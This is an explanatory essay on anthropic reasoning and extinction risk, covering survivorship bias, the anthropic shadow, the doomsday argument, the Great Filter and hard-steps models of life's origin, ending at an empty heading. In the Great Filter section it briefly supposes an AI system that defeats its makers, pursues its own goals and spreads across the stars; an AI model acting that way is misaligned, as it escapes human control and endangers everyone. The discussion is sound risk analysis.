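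Suppose the risk of extinction is either 50% or 1% per century, and a civilisation has survived for ten centuries. If the risk is 50%, the chance of surviving that long is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If it is 1%, the chance is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Survival therefore favours the lower risk by a likelihood ratio of about 926. Someone who first thought the two equally probable should now give the higher one a probability of about 0.1%.

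The objection is that anyone who checks the record has to be alive to do so. Whatever the risk was, everyone who looks back after ten centuries finds that all ten were safe. Given that someone is looking, the chance of finding survival is 100% on both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The forum essay *Don’t Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* uses this reasoning to argue against taking reassurance from failed predictions of doom. A common analogy is a fishing net with six-inch holes. If the catch contains only larger fish, we can't infer how many small fish live in the pond, because the net could not have caught them.

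Another forum essay, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, replies with a game of Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and another fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger, survives, and must choose a gun for a second round. Players who plan to keep the same gun survive both rounds about half the time, while players who plan to switch survive both about one time in 1,000. Surviving the first round is therefore evidence that the player picked the safer gun.

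An observation can be informative even if the observer could not have made a different one. Whether it is depends on how it came about, as Thomas (2024) shows in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* with an example about diet. David looks for ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and notes that none of them has ever had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence for the diet, because he could have found ten such people even if it were unhealthy. But if he had picked ten young people on the diet and all of them had reached 100, their survival would be good evidence that the diet is healthy. Whether humanity's survival is evidence of low risk depends on which of these two groups humanity resembles.

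### Self-sampling and self-indication

Philosophers have proposed two main rules for reasoning from one's own existence. According to the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were randomly selected from all the observers in some group who ever actually exist. *Another presumptuous philosopher* (2022) explains that someone who uses this rule starts with a view of what the world is probably like, formed without considering their own place in it, and then updates on finding themselves where they are. According to the self-indication assumption, your existence also favours hypotheses on which there are more observers. If one theory implies twice as many observers as another and the two are otherwise equally probable, the first becomes twice as probable as the second.

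Philosophers also call the group in the self-sampling assumption a reference class, although it contains observers rather than past cases. As with insurance, the choice of group can determine the answer. The table shows how strongly ten safe centuries favour the 1% risk over the 50% risk, assuming each civilisation has the same number of people in every century until it dies out.

| Assumption | Number of civilisations | Group of observers | Likelihood ratio |
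|---|---|---|---|
| Self-indication | One or many | Any that includes us | 926 |
| Self-sampling | One | People in the eleventh century | 926 |
| Self-sampling | One | Everyone who ever lives | 218 |
| Self-sampling | Very many | Everyone who ever lives | 18.5 |
| Self-sampling | Very many | People in their civilisation's eleventh century | 1 |

The self-indication assumption gives the ordinary answer because two effects cancel. With many civilisations, about 0.05% of all people live in an eleventh century if the risk per century is 50%, and about 0.9% do if it is 1%, a ratio of 18.5. But a civilisation lasts 100 centuries on average at the lower risk instead of two, so there are 50 times as many people. The assumption weights each risk by the number of people it implies, so the ratio becomes 18.5 × 50, or about 926.

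The last row is the only one in which survival gives no evidence about the risk, and it requires two assumptions. First, there are so many civilisations that some reach their eleventh century whatever the risk. Second, you compare yourself only with people at the same point in their history. *Against Anthropic Shadow* accepts that the first could be true but calls the second arbitrary. Outside a simple model, it is unclear whether "the same point" means 4.5 billion years after a planet formed or 100,000 years after its inhabitants learned to speak. The roulette game gives another reason to reject the second assumption. If millions of people played, and each survivor compared themselves only with other survivors, they would see no reason to keep the gun they had, and nearly all who switched would die.

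### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that selection makes natural disasters look rarer than they are. In their simplest model, a disaster such as a huge volcanic eruption happens in a given million years with probability P, and humanity survives it with probability Q. Among the histories in which people are still alive at the end, the share that contain an eruption is

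PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, the frequency that survivors find in their records is 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. The true probability is 5.5 times as high. This factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero, because survivors never find a disaster that kills everyone, however common such disasters are. Ćirković and colleagues say we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for such events.

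"Anthropic Shadow: Observation Selection Effects and Human Extinction Risks" calls the missing part of the record the anthropic shadow. The shadow covers the most severe events, especially recent ones, because life has had less time to recover from those. We could not find the crater of a 100-kilometre asteroid that struck in the last million years, because the impact would have left nobody to look for it. The paper predicts that the bias will affect estimates for asteroids, supervolcanoes, exploding stars and giant solar flares that rely mainly on evidence from Earth. Observations of other galaxies reduce the bias for exploding stars, and telescope surveys do the same for asteroids.

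The argument also applies to the safety of particle accelerators. In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees pointed out that cosmic rays with more energy than any accelerator could produce had been striking the Earth and Moon for about 4.5 billion years without destroying them. Ćirković and colleagues reply that this gives no reassurance, because nobody would have been left to notice if the rays had destroyed everything.

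### Why the shadow may not matter

The factor of 5.5 correctly describes what survivors will usually see if the true rate is 50%. A forecaster, however, needs to infer the true rate from what survivors see. Thomas argues that people who treat these two problems as the same forget that survival is itself evidence.

Suppose that the record covers eleven periods and contains one eruption, that each eruption had a 90% chance of killing everyone, and that the eruption rate is either one in two periods or one in eleven. The evidence has two parts:

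- Survival alone favours the lower rate by about 281 to 1, because frequent eruptions of this kind would probably have killed everyone.
- Given survival, finding one eruption favours the higher rate by about 3.9 to 1. Survivors typically see about one eruption in eleven periods at the higher rate, and none at the lower rate.

Together they favour the lower rate by 281/3.9, or about 72 to 1. We get exactly the same ratio if we ignore how deadly the eruptions were and treat the record as eleven coin tosses with one head. The shadow argument uses only the second part.

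*Against Anthropic Shadow* makes the same point about a planet where each catastrophe may turn the sky permanently green. People who still have a blue sky will have had fewer catastrophes, on average, than the true rate implies. They should not correct for this, because a blue sky is also a sign that catastrophes are rare. One commenter objected that people could live under a green sky but not after extinction, so they should take their own survival as given. The commenter later withdrew the argument.

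Thomas answers that objection by imagining Jill, who lives on Mars and was never in danger from Earth's volcanoes. She could have watched life on Earth end, so she can treat its survival as ordinary evidence about eruptions. Jack, on Earth, has the same geological records and knows the same facts about both planets. The only difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. It is hard to see how that could be evidence about volcanoes, so they should make the same estimate.

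A defender of the shadow could reply that Jack was bound to find himself on a planet with survivors, while Jill did not choose the planet she is watching for its survivors. But this reply again assumes that Jack should compare himself only with other survivors, as in the last row of the table. A defender could also say that Jill should not treat the record like a series of coin tosses, because eruptions affect how many people ever live and the self-sampling assumption makes that number relevant. Thomas (2021) rejects this in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, holding that people who know who and where they are should match their beliefs to the chances they know. If you know a coin is fair, you should give heads a 50% probability before the toss, even if heads would lead to billions of extra births.

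Thomas's principle implies that someone who has forgotten who and when they are must be extremely confident that the future population is large. Thomas accepts this odd result because nobody is ever in that position, whereas people toss coins every day. It seems better to accept an odd result there than in ordinary reasoning about volcanoes.

### The date of Earth's formation

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, looked for evidence that the selection effect could not distort. They considered events that would destroy whole planets, such as a chain reaction that turned ordinary matter into an exotic form. For most of these events, they could use the survival of other planets as evidence. The other planets, from Mercury to Neptune, have survived for 4.6 billion years, and we could have existed even if one of them had been destroyed, unless the same event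 would also have destroyed Earth.

That does not work for vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a lower-energy state. The collapse would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the date of Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay usually struck any given region within a billion years, very few regions would last long enough to form planets as late as Earth. Each extra three billion years would cut the number of surviving regions about twentyfold, so nearly all observers would live on planets that formed much earlier than ours.

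They combined this idea with a model of when habitable planets form, and calculated that the average time before such a catastrophe is more than 2.5 billion years at 95% confidence, or 1.1 billion years at 99.9% confidence. The calculation assumes a constant rate of catastrophes, and they thought errors in the planet model could change the result by about 20%. An earlier safety report had suggested that nature produces the dangerous kinds of collision at least 1,000 times as often as particle accelerators do, so they put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year.

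In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Adrian Kent objected that the date of Earth's formation is not evidence about most catastrophes. An asteroid cannot destroy a planet that does not exist yet, so planets that formed early and late have the same chance of surviving their first few billion years. He is right about asteroids, but vacuum decay would also stop later planets from forming. In their revised paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and rely on the formation date only for vacuum decay.

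Kent also pointed out that, on the safety report's most cautious assumptions, nature produces such collisions only ten times as often as accelerators do, which would raise the limit to one in ten billion per year. He did not find even one in a trillion reassuring. With six billion people then alive, that risk amounts to 0.006 expected deaths a year, not counting the future generations who would never be born.

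If Thomas is right, we don't need to correct for survivorship bias and can take the 13.7 billion years without vacuum decay at face value. That gives a lower limit of about 4.5 billion years on the average time before decay, at 95% confidence. This is stronger than the limit Tegmark and Bostrom got by trying to avoid the bias.

### Testing the natural extinction bound

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived their limits from the survival record, then checked whether selection could have biased them. The limits of 1 in 87,000 and 1 in 14,000 a year assume that *Homo sapiens* is 200,000 years old. If our species is as old as the 315,000-year-old fossils found in Morocco, the limits become about 1 in 137,000 and 1 in 23,000. Counting the whole genus *Homo*, which is about two million years old, lowers the first limit to 1 in 870,000.

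To test for selection, they supposed that early humans could not study their own past until they had taken some further step, such as developing language or science. They tried four models of how long this takes:

- a single step with a constant chance of happening each year
- a single step that becomes more likely over time
- several steps that have to happen in order
- a fixed waiting time

In the first model, selection hardly matters. Even if the step would normally take billions of years, the limit of 1 in 87,000 loosens only to about 1 in 53,000, and the limit of 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000. If species like ours usually died out within 1,000 years, the few that developed science before dying out would have done so very quickly, and would look back on a record of about 1,000 years. A record of 200,000 years would be surprising at such a high risk, even for these survivors.

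The result changes if the waiting time is fixed. If science always takes 200,000 years to develop, every species that studies its past will find that it has survived at least that long, so its survival gives no evidence about the risk. Models in which science requires many steps, or in which the chance of developing it rises very steeply over time, come close to this. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such models implausible. If species like ours died out every 10,000 years on average, the chance of lasting 200,000 years would be about 1 in 500 million by their formula (they give 1 in 200 million). It would be strange to accept that much luck in survival while ruling out similar luck in developing science early. There is evidence of art and advanced tools in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western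 Asia.

Other evidence depends less on our own survival. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and the fossil record contains only 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, about one every 30 million. There is also evidence from the eruption of Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago. Most species of great ape show no sign of a population collapse at that time, and people in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption. This suggests that humanity did not survive Toba by extraordinary luck, although Ćirković and colleagues describe the eruption as a near existential catastrophe because it may have reduced humanity to about 1,000 people.

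Thomas thinks even the small corrections are a mistake. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take it as given that humans survived long enough to develop science, but that survival is also evidence of low risk. Once we count it as evidence, the correction disappears in all four models, including the one with a fixed waiting time. Because the corrections were small, both sides accept roughly the same limits.

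### The doomsday argument

The physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie applied self-sampling to the future. They argued that our place in the order of human births makes an early end to humanity more probable than we would otherwise think. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, sets out the argument with numbers:

1. About 60 billion people have been born so far, so your birth rank is roughly 60 billion.
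2. Suppose for simplicity that the total number of people who will ever live is either 200 billion, if humanity ends fairly soon, or 200 trillion, if it lasts.
3. You should reason as if you were a random sample from everyone who will ever live.
4. Your chance of having your exact birth rank is then 1 in 200 billion if humanity ends soon and 1 in 200 trillion if it lasts. The likelihood ratio is 1,000 in favour of an early end.
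5. You should therefore multiply your prior odds of an early end by 1,000. If you started at 5%, you should now be at 98%.

More recent estimates put the number of births at nearly 120 billion, but the likelihood ratio is the same for any birth rank below 200 billion. Bostrom's *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* compares the reasoning to drawing a numbered ball from an urn that holds either ten balls or a million. If the number is ten or lower, you can be almost certain that the urn holds only ten.

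The astrophysicist Richard Gott reached a milder conclusion by using time instead of births. If we are observing humanity at a random moment in its history, there is a 95% chance that we are in the middle 95% of it. Since humanity is about 200,000 years old, this implies a 95% chance that it will last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. Gott's reasoning leads to the continuous-time version of Laplace's rule, which gives the same 0.05% chance of extinction in the next century.

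His method gives a very different answer if we count births instead of years. With 60 billion births so far, there should be between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion more. At today's rate of about 130 million a year, humanity would last between 12 and 18,000 more years. The lower limit falls from millennia to about a decade because population growth has made so many of the births recent. The argument provides no basis for choosing between years and births.

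### Replies to the doomsday argument

The third premise is the self-sampling assumption, which most replies dispute. Olum would add the self-indication assumption. Under it, your existence favours humanity lasting by 1,000 to 1, because there will be 1,000 times as many people if it does. This exactly cancels the evidence from your birth rank, and your estimate returns to 5%.

He defends this with a thought experiment in which God tosses a coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or 1,000 if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Leslie and Bostrom would say that the probability of heads was 50% before you saw your number and is 99% now. Olum would say that it was 1% before and is 50% now. He compares you to a volunteer in a large pool from which an experimenter draws either ten or 1,000 people, so that being chosen is evidence that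 she drew 1,000. Leslie and Bostrom would be right if she had promised to include you however the coin landed, but she could not have made that promise to everyone in the 1,000 rooms.

The self-indication assumption also has an awkward consequence, which Bostrom illustrates with a presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have two theories of the universe that fit the evidence equally well, but one implies a trillion times as many observers. They are about to run an experiment to decide between them. The philosopher tells them it is unnecessary because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more probable, but few people would cancel the experiment for that reason.

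Thomas's reply to the doomsday argument does not need the self-indication assumption. In his example, humanity has a known 50% chance of ending after 100 billion people and a 50% chance of reaching 100 quadrillion, and you learn that you are the 70 billionth. The doomsday argument implies that this should raise your odds of an early end a millionfold. Thomas holds that you should follow known chances, so your probability should be 50% once you know your place, just as it should be 50% for heads on a fair coin. The principle applies less directly to AI, where the chances are not known, but it removes the reason to multiply an estimate of AI risk by a factor based on birth rank.

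The doomsday argument also has consequences that are hard to accept. Olum describes a nearby star that has a 90% chance of exploding and doing serious damage on Earth. Humanity resolves to colonise space, and so produce an enormous population, only if the star explodes. The doomsday argument implies that this plan makes the explosion very unlikely, because the explosion would then put us among the earliest people ever born. The same reasoning would apply even if the star had already exploded and its light had not yet reached us.

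Another problem is deciding who belongs in the group. If God's rooms might have held chimpanzees, the answer depends on whether you count chimpanzees as observers, even though you already know that you are not a chimpanzee. The same problem arises for our descendants, who might change so much that they no longer belong to the group. Births in the group could then end without anyone dying early.

According to *Universal Doomsday* (2013), the original doomsday argument fails if there are many civilisations, but it returns as evidence about how long civilisations in general last. Its conclusion is then only mildly pessimistic for many reasonable priors. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) argues instead that favouring larger populations does not avoid the doomsday argument, and puts the risk of global catastrophe above 0.2% a year, or about 18% a century. That figure depends on self-sampling, not on any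 study of weapons, diseases or AI, so anyone who rejects self-sampling has no reason to accept it.

### The Great Filter

The Milky Way has more than 100 billion stars, many of them older than the Sun. A civilisation that spread at 1% of the speed of light could cross it in about ten million years, yet astronomers have found no sign of one. In the 1990s Robin Hanson concluded that at least one step between lifeless matter and a civilisation that spreads across the stars must be extremely improbable. He called this the Great Filter. If it lies in our past, for example because life hardly ever begins, the silence is not a sign of danger ahead. If it lies in our future, something stops nearly every civilisation that reaches our stage. In 2024 the astronomer Michael Garrett suggested that the filter might be AI, which could destroy civilisations before they settle other planets.

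To be the filter, AI would have to stop nearly every civilisation, because if it destroyed only half of them, the other half could still fill the galaxy. It would also have to leave nothing visible behind. An AI system that had defeated its makers and was pursuing its own goals could use the energy and matter of other stars, just as a civilisation could. If this had happened often, we should see the machines. Some AI catastrophes would leave nothing for us to see, for example if people used AI to design a plague that killed everyone, or if the AI system broke down with no one left to run its power stations. But for AI to be the filter, almost every civilisation would have to end in one of these ways.

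An invented example shows how little the silence changes the risk. Suppose there is a 50% chance that civilisations are extremely rare and a 50% chance that they are common. Suppose also that all civilisations, including ours, meet the same fate:

| Fate | Probability | Visible from afar? |
|---|---|---|
| They survive and spread | 80% | Yes |
| AI destroys them and spreads | 15% | Yes |
| AI destroys them and leaves no trace | 1% | No |
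| Something else ends them quietly | 4% | No |

Before we look at the sky, the probability that AI destroys us is 16%. The silence rules out the two visible fates only if civilisations are common. After we see the silence, the probability that civilisations are rare rises from 50% to about 95%, but the probability that AI destroys us rises only slightly, to (0.5 × 16% + 0.5 × 1%)/0.525, or 16.2%.

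The self-indication assumption leads to a much darker answer, as the researcher Katja Grace pointed out in 2010. If civilisations are common, there are far more observers at our stage, so under this assumption our existence is strong evidence that they are common. The silence then implies that something quiet lies ahead of nearly all of them. If there are a million times as many civilisations in the common case, a quiet end for humanity becomes almost certain. But AI would be responsible in only one case in five, because the other quiet dangers started out four times as probable, so the risk from AI rises only from 16% to 20%. The assumption therefore cancels the doomsday argument but can lead to an equally gloomy conclusion about the future.

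The lack of any sign of alien civilisations may need little explanation. In 2018 Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord calculated the number of civilisations using the full range of scientific uncertainty about each step instead of a single best guess. They found a substantial chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

A selection effect may also influence what we see. An AI system that spread at 99% of the speed of light from a million light years away would arrive only about 10,000 years after the first light from its expansion. If it used up the planets it reached, new observers would evolve only in places it had not reached yet. The empty sky is therefore weaker evidence against fast-spreading AI than against slow-spreading AI, for the same reason that nobody could see vacuum decay coming.

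### Nuclear near misses and AI

Even if survivors don't need to correct their record for selection bias, most of it predates AI systems capable of causing a catastrophe, so it cannot measure the danger from AI. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* mentions the reply that there are specific reasons to fear AI, but instead argues that survivors will always underestimate the risk of extinction. The reply about AI is stronger because it does not depend on a disputed theory of selection.

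Selection could still distort the records that people compare with AI, such as the record of nuclear weapons, which several countries have held for decades without a nuclear war between them. Suppose there have been ten serious near misses, and the chance of war was either 10% in each or 50% in each. The probability of avoiding war all ten times is 35% in the first case and 0.1% in the second, so the record is about 357 times as likely if the lower figure is right.

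The assumption most favourable to the anthropic shadow is that there are many worlds like ours and we should compare ourselves only with people living at the same date. Many of those people would live in worlds that had already had a war. The ratio would fall from 357 only to about 265 if a war halved the population, but to about 11 if it killed 99% of people. The shadow could therefore matter a great deal for disasters that kill almost everyone, but it has little effect on the record of wars that most people would survive.

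Ordinary selection bias is probably a bigger problem. Governments keep many nuclear incidents secret. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was false, but the public did not hear about it until the 1990s. Researchers who count near misses have only the cases that someone chose to reveal, and they have to judge afterwards how close each one came to war. If they miss incidents, they will underestimate how often crises occur. They may also overestimate how dangerous a typical crisis was, since people are more likely to talk about the frightening ones.

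## Learning from one origin of life

We know of only one origin of life, and nobody would be here to study it if it had failed. Researchers have still tried to estimate from this one case how likely life is to begin on a planet like Earth. Some have used the same methods to ask how hard it is to produce intelligence.

### An early start

Earth had oceans by about 4.4 billion years ago, and fossils from Greenland show that it had life by 3.7 billion years ago. The brightening Sun will probably make the planet uninhabitable for plants and animals in about a billion years. Life therefore appeared in roughly the first eighth of the time available. Many scientists have concluded that life begins easily under the right conditions, since a very improbable event would be unlikely to happen so soon. In 2002 Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis calculated, with 95% confidence, that life begins within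 a billion years on more than 13% of planets like Earth.

A selection effect weakens this argument. After life began on Earth, evolution took nearly four billion years to produce observers. If it always takes that long, observers can live only on planets where life began early, so they will all find an early start even if life rarely begins. Brewer (2008), in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, concluded that the early start is some evidence that life is common, but that life could still have begun only once in the history of the universe.

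*Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth* (Spiegel and Turner, 2011) measures the strength of this evidence using a model in which life has the same chance of beginning in any year. Let a be the time within which life did begin on Earth, and b the time within which it had to begin for observers to exist by now. If life begins easily, it almost always begins within a. If it hardly ever begins, a start within b is equally likely to come at any moment in b, so the chance that it comes within a is a/b. The likelihood ratio in favour of an easy start is therefore about b/a.

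Favourable dates give 200 million years for a and 3 billion for b, a ratio of 15. More cautious dates give 800 million years for a and 900 million for b, and the ratio of 1.1 is hardly evidence at all. A ratio of 300 would require life to have begun within 10 million years, which no direct evidence supports.

### How the prior decides the answer

Even with a ratio of 15, people can still disagree widely. Someone who began with even odds that life starts easily should now be 94% confident, but someone who began at 1% should be only 13% confident.

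Most people have no definite starting figure, so Spiegel and Turner tried three priors that might each seem neutral. All three allowed life to begin at any rate from once in a trillion years to once in a million years.

- If one spreads the probability evenly over the rate, 99.9% of it goes to rates faster than one start per billion years. The answer is that life begins easily.
- If one spreads it evenly over the average waiting time, 99.9% goes to waits longer than a billion years. The answer is that life rarely begins.
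- If one gives every order of magnitude the same weight, the two sides start out equal. The favourable dates then leave roughly a one-in-ten chance that the average wait exceeds a billion years.

With the first two priors, the fossils make almost no difference. Spiegel and Turner prefer the third, but the result then depends on the slowest rate it includes. If the range extends down to about one origin of life in the observable universe, the one-in-ten chance rises to about 38%. Lineweaver and Davis in effect spread their prior evenly over the probability that life begins within a billion years. That prior gives only a one-in-a-million chance that the probability is below one in a million, so they had nearly ruled out very rare life before they looked at any dates.

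A second, independent origin of life would be far better evidence, because we could exist without one. Suppose life had a one-in-a-million chance of starting on Mars if it is rare and a good chance if it is common. Finding that it had started there independently would favour the hypothesis that life is common by hundreds of thousands to one.

### Kipping's odds and the date of the first life

Spiegel and Turner chose fixed values for how long evolution takes to produce observers. Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, treated that time as unknown too. He compared two extremes, one in which life almost always begins quickly on a planet like Earth and one in which it almost never begins at all. If T is the time for which Earth stays habitable and t is the time life took to appear in the record, the odds in favour of a quick start are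 at least about

T / 2t

The factor of 2 arises because planets where life begins early have longer to produce observers, so they make up a larger share of the planets with observers. If life is slow to begin, the chance that observers find that life on their planet began within the first t years is about 2t/T instead of t/T. The formula gives a minimum because it assumes that intelligence is also very slow to evolve. If intelligence evolves faster, the selection effect is weaker and the odds rise.

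With T at 5.3 billion years, the odds depend on which evidence of early life one accepts:

| Earliest evidence of life | Age (billion years) | Delay after oceans formed (billion years) | Minimum odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microfossils in Western Australia | 3.465 | 0.94 | 2.8 to 1 |
| Fossil microbial mats in Greenland | 3.7 | 0.70 | 3.8 to 1 |
| Carbon inside a zircon crystal | 4.1 | 0.30 | 8.7 to 1 |
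| Last common ancestor of all living things | 4.2 | 0.20 | 13 to 1 |

The carbon is disputed because processes other than life might have produced it. The date in the last row comes from a 2024 study, which compared pairs of genes that had duplicated before this ancestor lived and used fossils to calibrate how fast the genes changed. Kipping (2025) pointed out in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* that this date raises the odds above 10 to 1, the conventional threshold for strong evidence, but warned that the date may not survive scrutiny.

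Passing the threshold makes only a small difference. For someone who began with even odds, the change from 8.7 to 13 raises the probability from 90% to 93%. Kipping describes his odds as independent of the prior. That is true of the likelihood ratio, but what someone should conclude from it still depends on their prior.

*Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* suggests another possible explanation for life's early start. An improbable step may happen early if it has to occur before an easier one that leads to a dead end. For example, a simpler genetic code might have formed more readily but never supported complex organisms. If such codes took over most planets within a few hundred million years, observers would exist only where a better code had formed first. They would find that their own kind of life began quickly, however improbable it was.

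### From Earth to the universe

Even if life starts quickly on planets like Earth, it could still be rare, because such planets may be rare. Intelligence could be rare too. Kipping used our late arrival to estimate odds of about 3 to 2 that intelligence would rarely evolve again if Earth's history were repeated, but those odds are too close to even to be conclusive.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, showed that Brewer's earlier calculation and a simplified version of Kipping's are compatible. Brewer had treated the present age of the Earth as background knowledge, while Kipping counted it as evidence. The new paper adds a factor for the fact that anyone exists. This factor counts only against rates of life beginning that are so low that we would expect no observers anywhere. If there are a million habitable planets, the factor is almost the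 same whether life begins on ten of them or all of them. Brewer and colleagues conclude that the early start still doesn't rule out very rare life. Someone who accepts the self-indication assumption would disagree, since on that view our existence strongly favours theories with more observers.

### Carter's hard steps

In 1983 Brandon Carter noticed that the time evolution took to produce people was within a factor of about two of the time the Sun would keep Earth habitable. He saw no reason for the two times to be similar. If evolution usually produced observers much faster, we should have appeared on a much younger Earth. If it usually took far longer than a star lasts, most planets would never have observers, and the few that did would have to produce them within their star's lifetime. Carter thought this second possibility best explained the coincidence.

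He proposed that evolution had to pass one or more hard steps, each so improbable that its expected waiting time far exceeds the time available. Suppose that n of them have to happen in order within a window of T years, and that each has its own tiny, constant chance per year once the previous one has happened. The probability that they fall in any particular set of years is almost exactly the product of these n chances, whichever years they are. So if we know that all n steps happened within the window, every possible set of dates is equally probable, as if someone had picked n dates at random from the window and put them in order.

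On average, n random dates divide the window into n + 1 equal gaps. The expected date of the last step is therefore

nT / (n + 1)

and the expected time left is T/(n + 1). With 5.5 billion habitable years, we get:

| Number of hard steps | Expected date of the last step (billion years) | Expected time left (billion years) | Chance of at least 1 billion years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 82% |
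| 2 | 3.67 | 1.83 | 67% |
| 4 | 4.40 | 1.10 | 45% |
| 5 | 4.58 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 7 | 4.81 | 0.69 | 25% |
| 12 | 5.08 | 0.42 | 9% |

If Earth has about a billion years left, four or five hard steps fit best. But one observation isn't enough to determine the number. With a single hard step, there would be an 18% chance of having a billion years or less left, and even twelve steps can't be ruled out. The estimate also depends on forecasts of Earth's climate. Carter expected the planet to stay habitable for about five billion more years, so he thought there had been only one or two hard steps. A recent estimate of 1.8 billion years would suggest two or three.

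### Why the waiting times hide the difficulty

We can't infer how difficult a hard step was from how long it took. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, illustrate the reason with an example from Robin Hanson. Someone has an hour to open five combination locks by trial and error, and the average time needed ranges from 36 seconds for the easiest lock to 100 hours for the hardest. Almost everyone fails, but those who succeed will have spent roughly the same time on each of the three hardest locks, perhaps a quarter of an hour or a little more. Replacing the 100-hour lock with one that takes a million years on average would make success far rarer, but would hardly change the times of those who succeeded.

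The same is true of planets. If two hard steps have expected waits of 100 billion years each, about 0.15% of planets will complete both within 5.5 billion years. If the second wait is 100 trillion years instead, the share falls to about 1.5 in a million. In both cases, the successful planets complete the first step after about 1.8 billion years on average and the second after about 3.7 billion. A long observed wait is good evidence that a step was not very easy, but we can learn almost nothing from it about how hard the step was.

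Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, built a model around this asymmetry. In one version, they included the origin of life, the origin of eukaryotes (organisms such as plants and animals, whose cells have a nucleus) and the evolution of human intelligence. They let the expected wait for each step range from the time a bacterium takes to divide to 10¹⁹ years, giving every order of magnitude the same weight. They then updated these priors using the dates of the steps, allowing for the fact that only successful planets have observers.

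| Chance that intelligence evolves on a planet like Earth | Probability before using the dates | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 100 | 27% | 0.2% |
| Above 1 in 10¹² | 51% | 6% |
| Above 1 in 10²⁴ | 84% | 30% |

These figures depend heavily on the prior. The dates rule out short waits but cannot distinguish long waits from extremely long ones, so most of the remaining probability goes to the longest waits the prior allowed. If the prior had limited waits to about 6 billion years, there would be a 50% probability that intelligence has more than a one-in-ten chance of evolving. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think such a low limit is unrealistic, because a step might depend on many rare changes happening together. That is a reasonable view about biology, but it isn't derived from the timing data.

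### Waiting for oxygen

Earth scientists have another explanation for the delay. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) argues that there may have been no hard steps, because conditions on Earth did not allow some of these events until late in its history. For more than half of that history, the air contained almost no oxygen. Oxygen reached roughly its present level only about 400 million years ago. People need at least half of today's level to live somewhere permanently, and open fires need nearly 90%. If the paper is right, humans appeared so late because they could not have lived during the first nine-tenths of Earth's history.

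The five most popular candidates for hard steps are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, eukaryotic cells, animals, and humans. These events happened at fairly regular intervals, averaging 0.84 billion years, which many people take as support for Carter. But the formula gives equal gaps only on average. Five dates picked at random from 5.5 billion years would usually be much less regular, with the shortest gap averaging 0.15 billion years and the longest more than 2 billion. The longest gap between the real events is only two or three times the shortest, so their regularity is weak support at best.

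Most biologists consider these events improbable because each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues suggest other reasons why we might see only one case. Evidence of others may have disappeared. More than a billion years ago, a cell took in a photosynthetic bacterium and became the ancestor of plants and algae. Biologists long thought this event was unique, until they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same thing about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, we would not know about them. Alternatively, the first organisms to acquire an ability may have taken all the available space and food, or changed the environment so that no others could follow. For example, life probably began without oxygen, which its descendants later released into the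 air.

This account weakens the case for hard steps but doesn't show that the steps were easy. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a model in which the last steps had to wait for oxygen, and it still assigned more than 60% of the probability to chances below 1 in 10¹². That result again depends largely on the prior for very long waits. A more direct problem for the account is that the rise of oxygen might itself have been improbable. Mills and colleagues think it was probably just a matter of time once photosynthesis had evolved, but accept that if it was not, there would still be hard steps, in the form of geological events.

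### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Telescopes may soon be able to study the atmospheres of many rocky planets. If the origin of life is a hard step, signs of life will be rare. If life starts easily but photosynthesis or the build-up of oxygen is hard, many planets should have an atmosphere like that of the early Earth, and few should have one rich in oxygen. If Mills and colleagues are right, both kinds of atmosphere should be common, with the oxygen-rich ones on older planets. Even that result would not show that intelligence is common, because that would require signs of technology.

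Other evidence could come from Earth. Biologists can look for repeated origins of supposedly unique traits and measure how much oxygen each step needed. If an event happened soon after its conditions were first met, its date no longer suggests a long wait for an unlikely event. Multicellular life, which appears to have evolved more than 40 times, is already a poor candidate for a hard step. Finding older traces of a single event would help much less. According to Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, even eukaryotes three billion years old would not exclude an expected wait of more than a trillion years.

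The model also implies that planets around red dwarfs, small stars that can last a trillion years, are much less suitable for complex life than Earth is. If they were equally suitable, hard steps would succeed there at least 10,000 times as often, and we should be surprised to find ourselves orbiting the Sun. Climate models and observations could test this prediction.

### Is intelligence easy to build?

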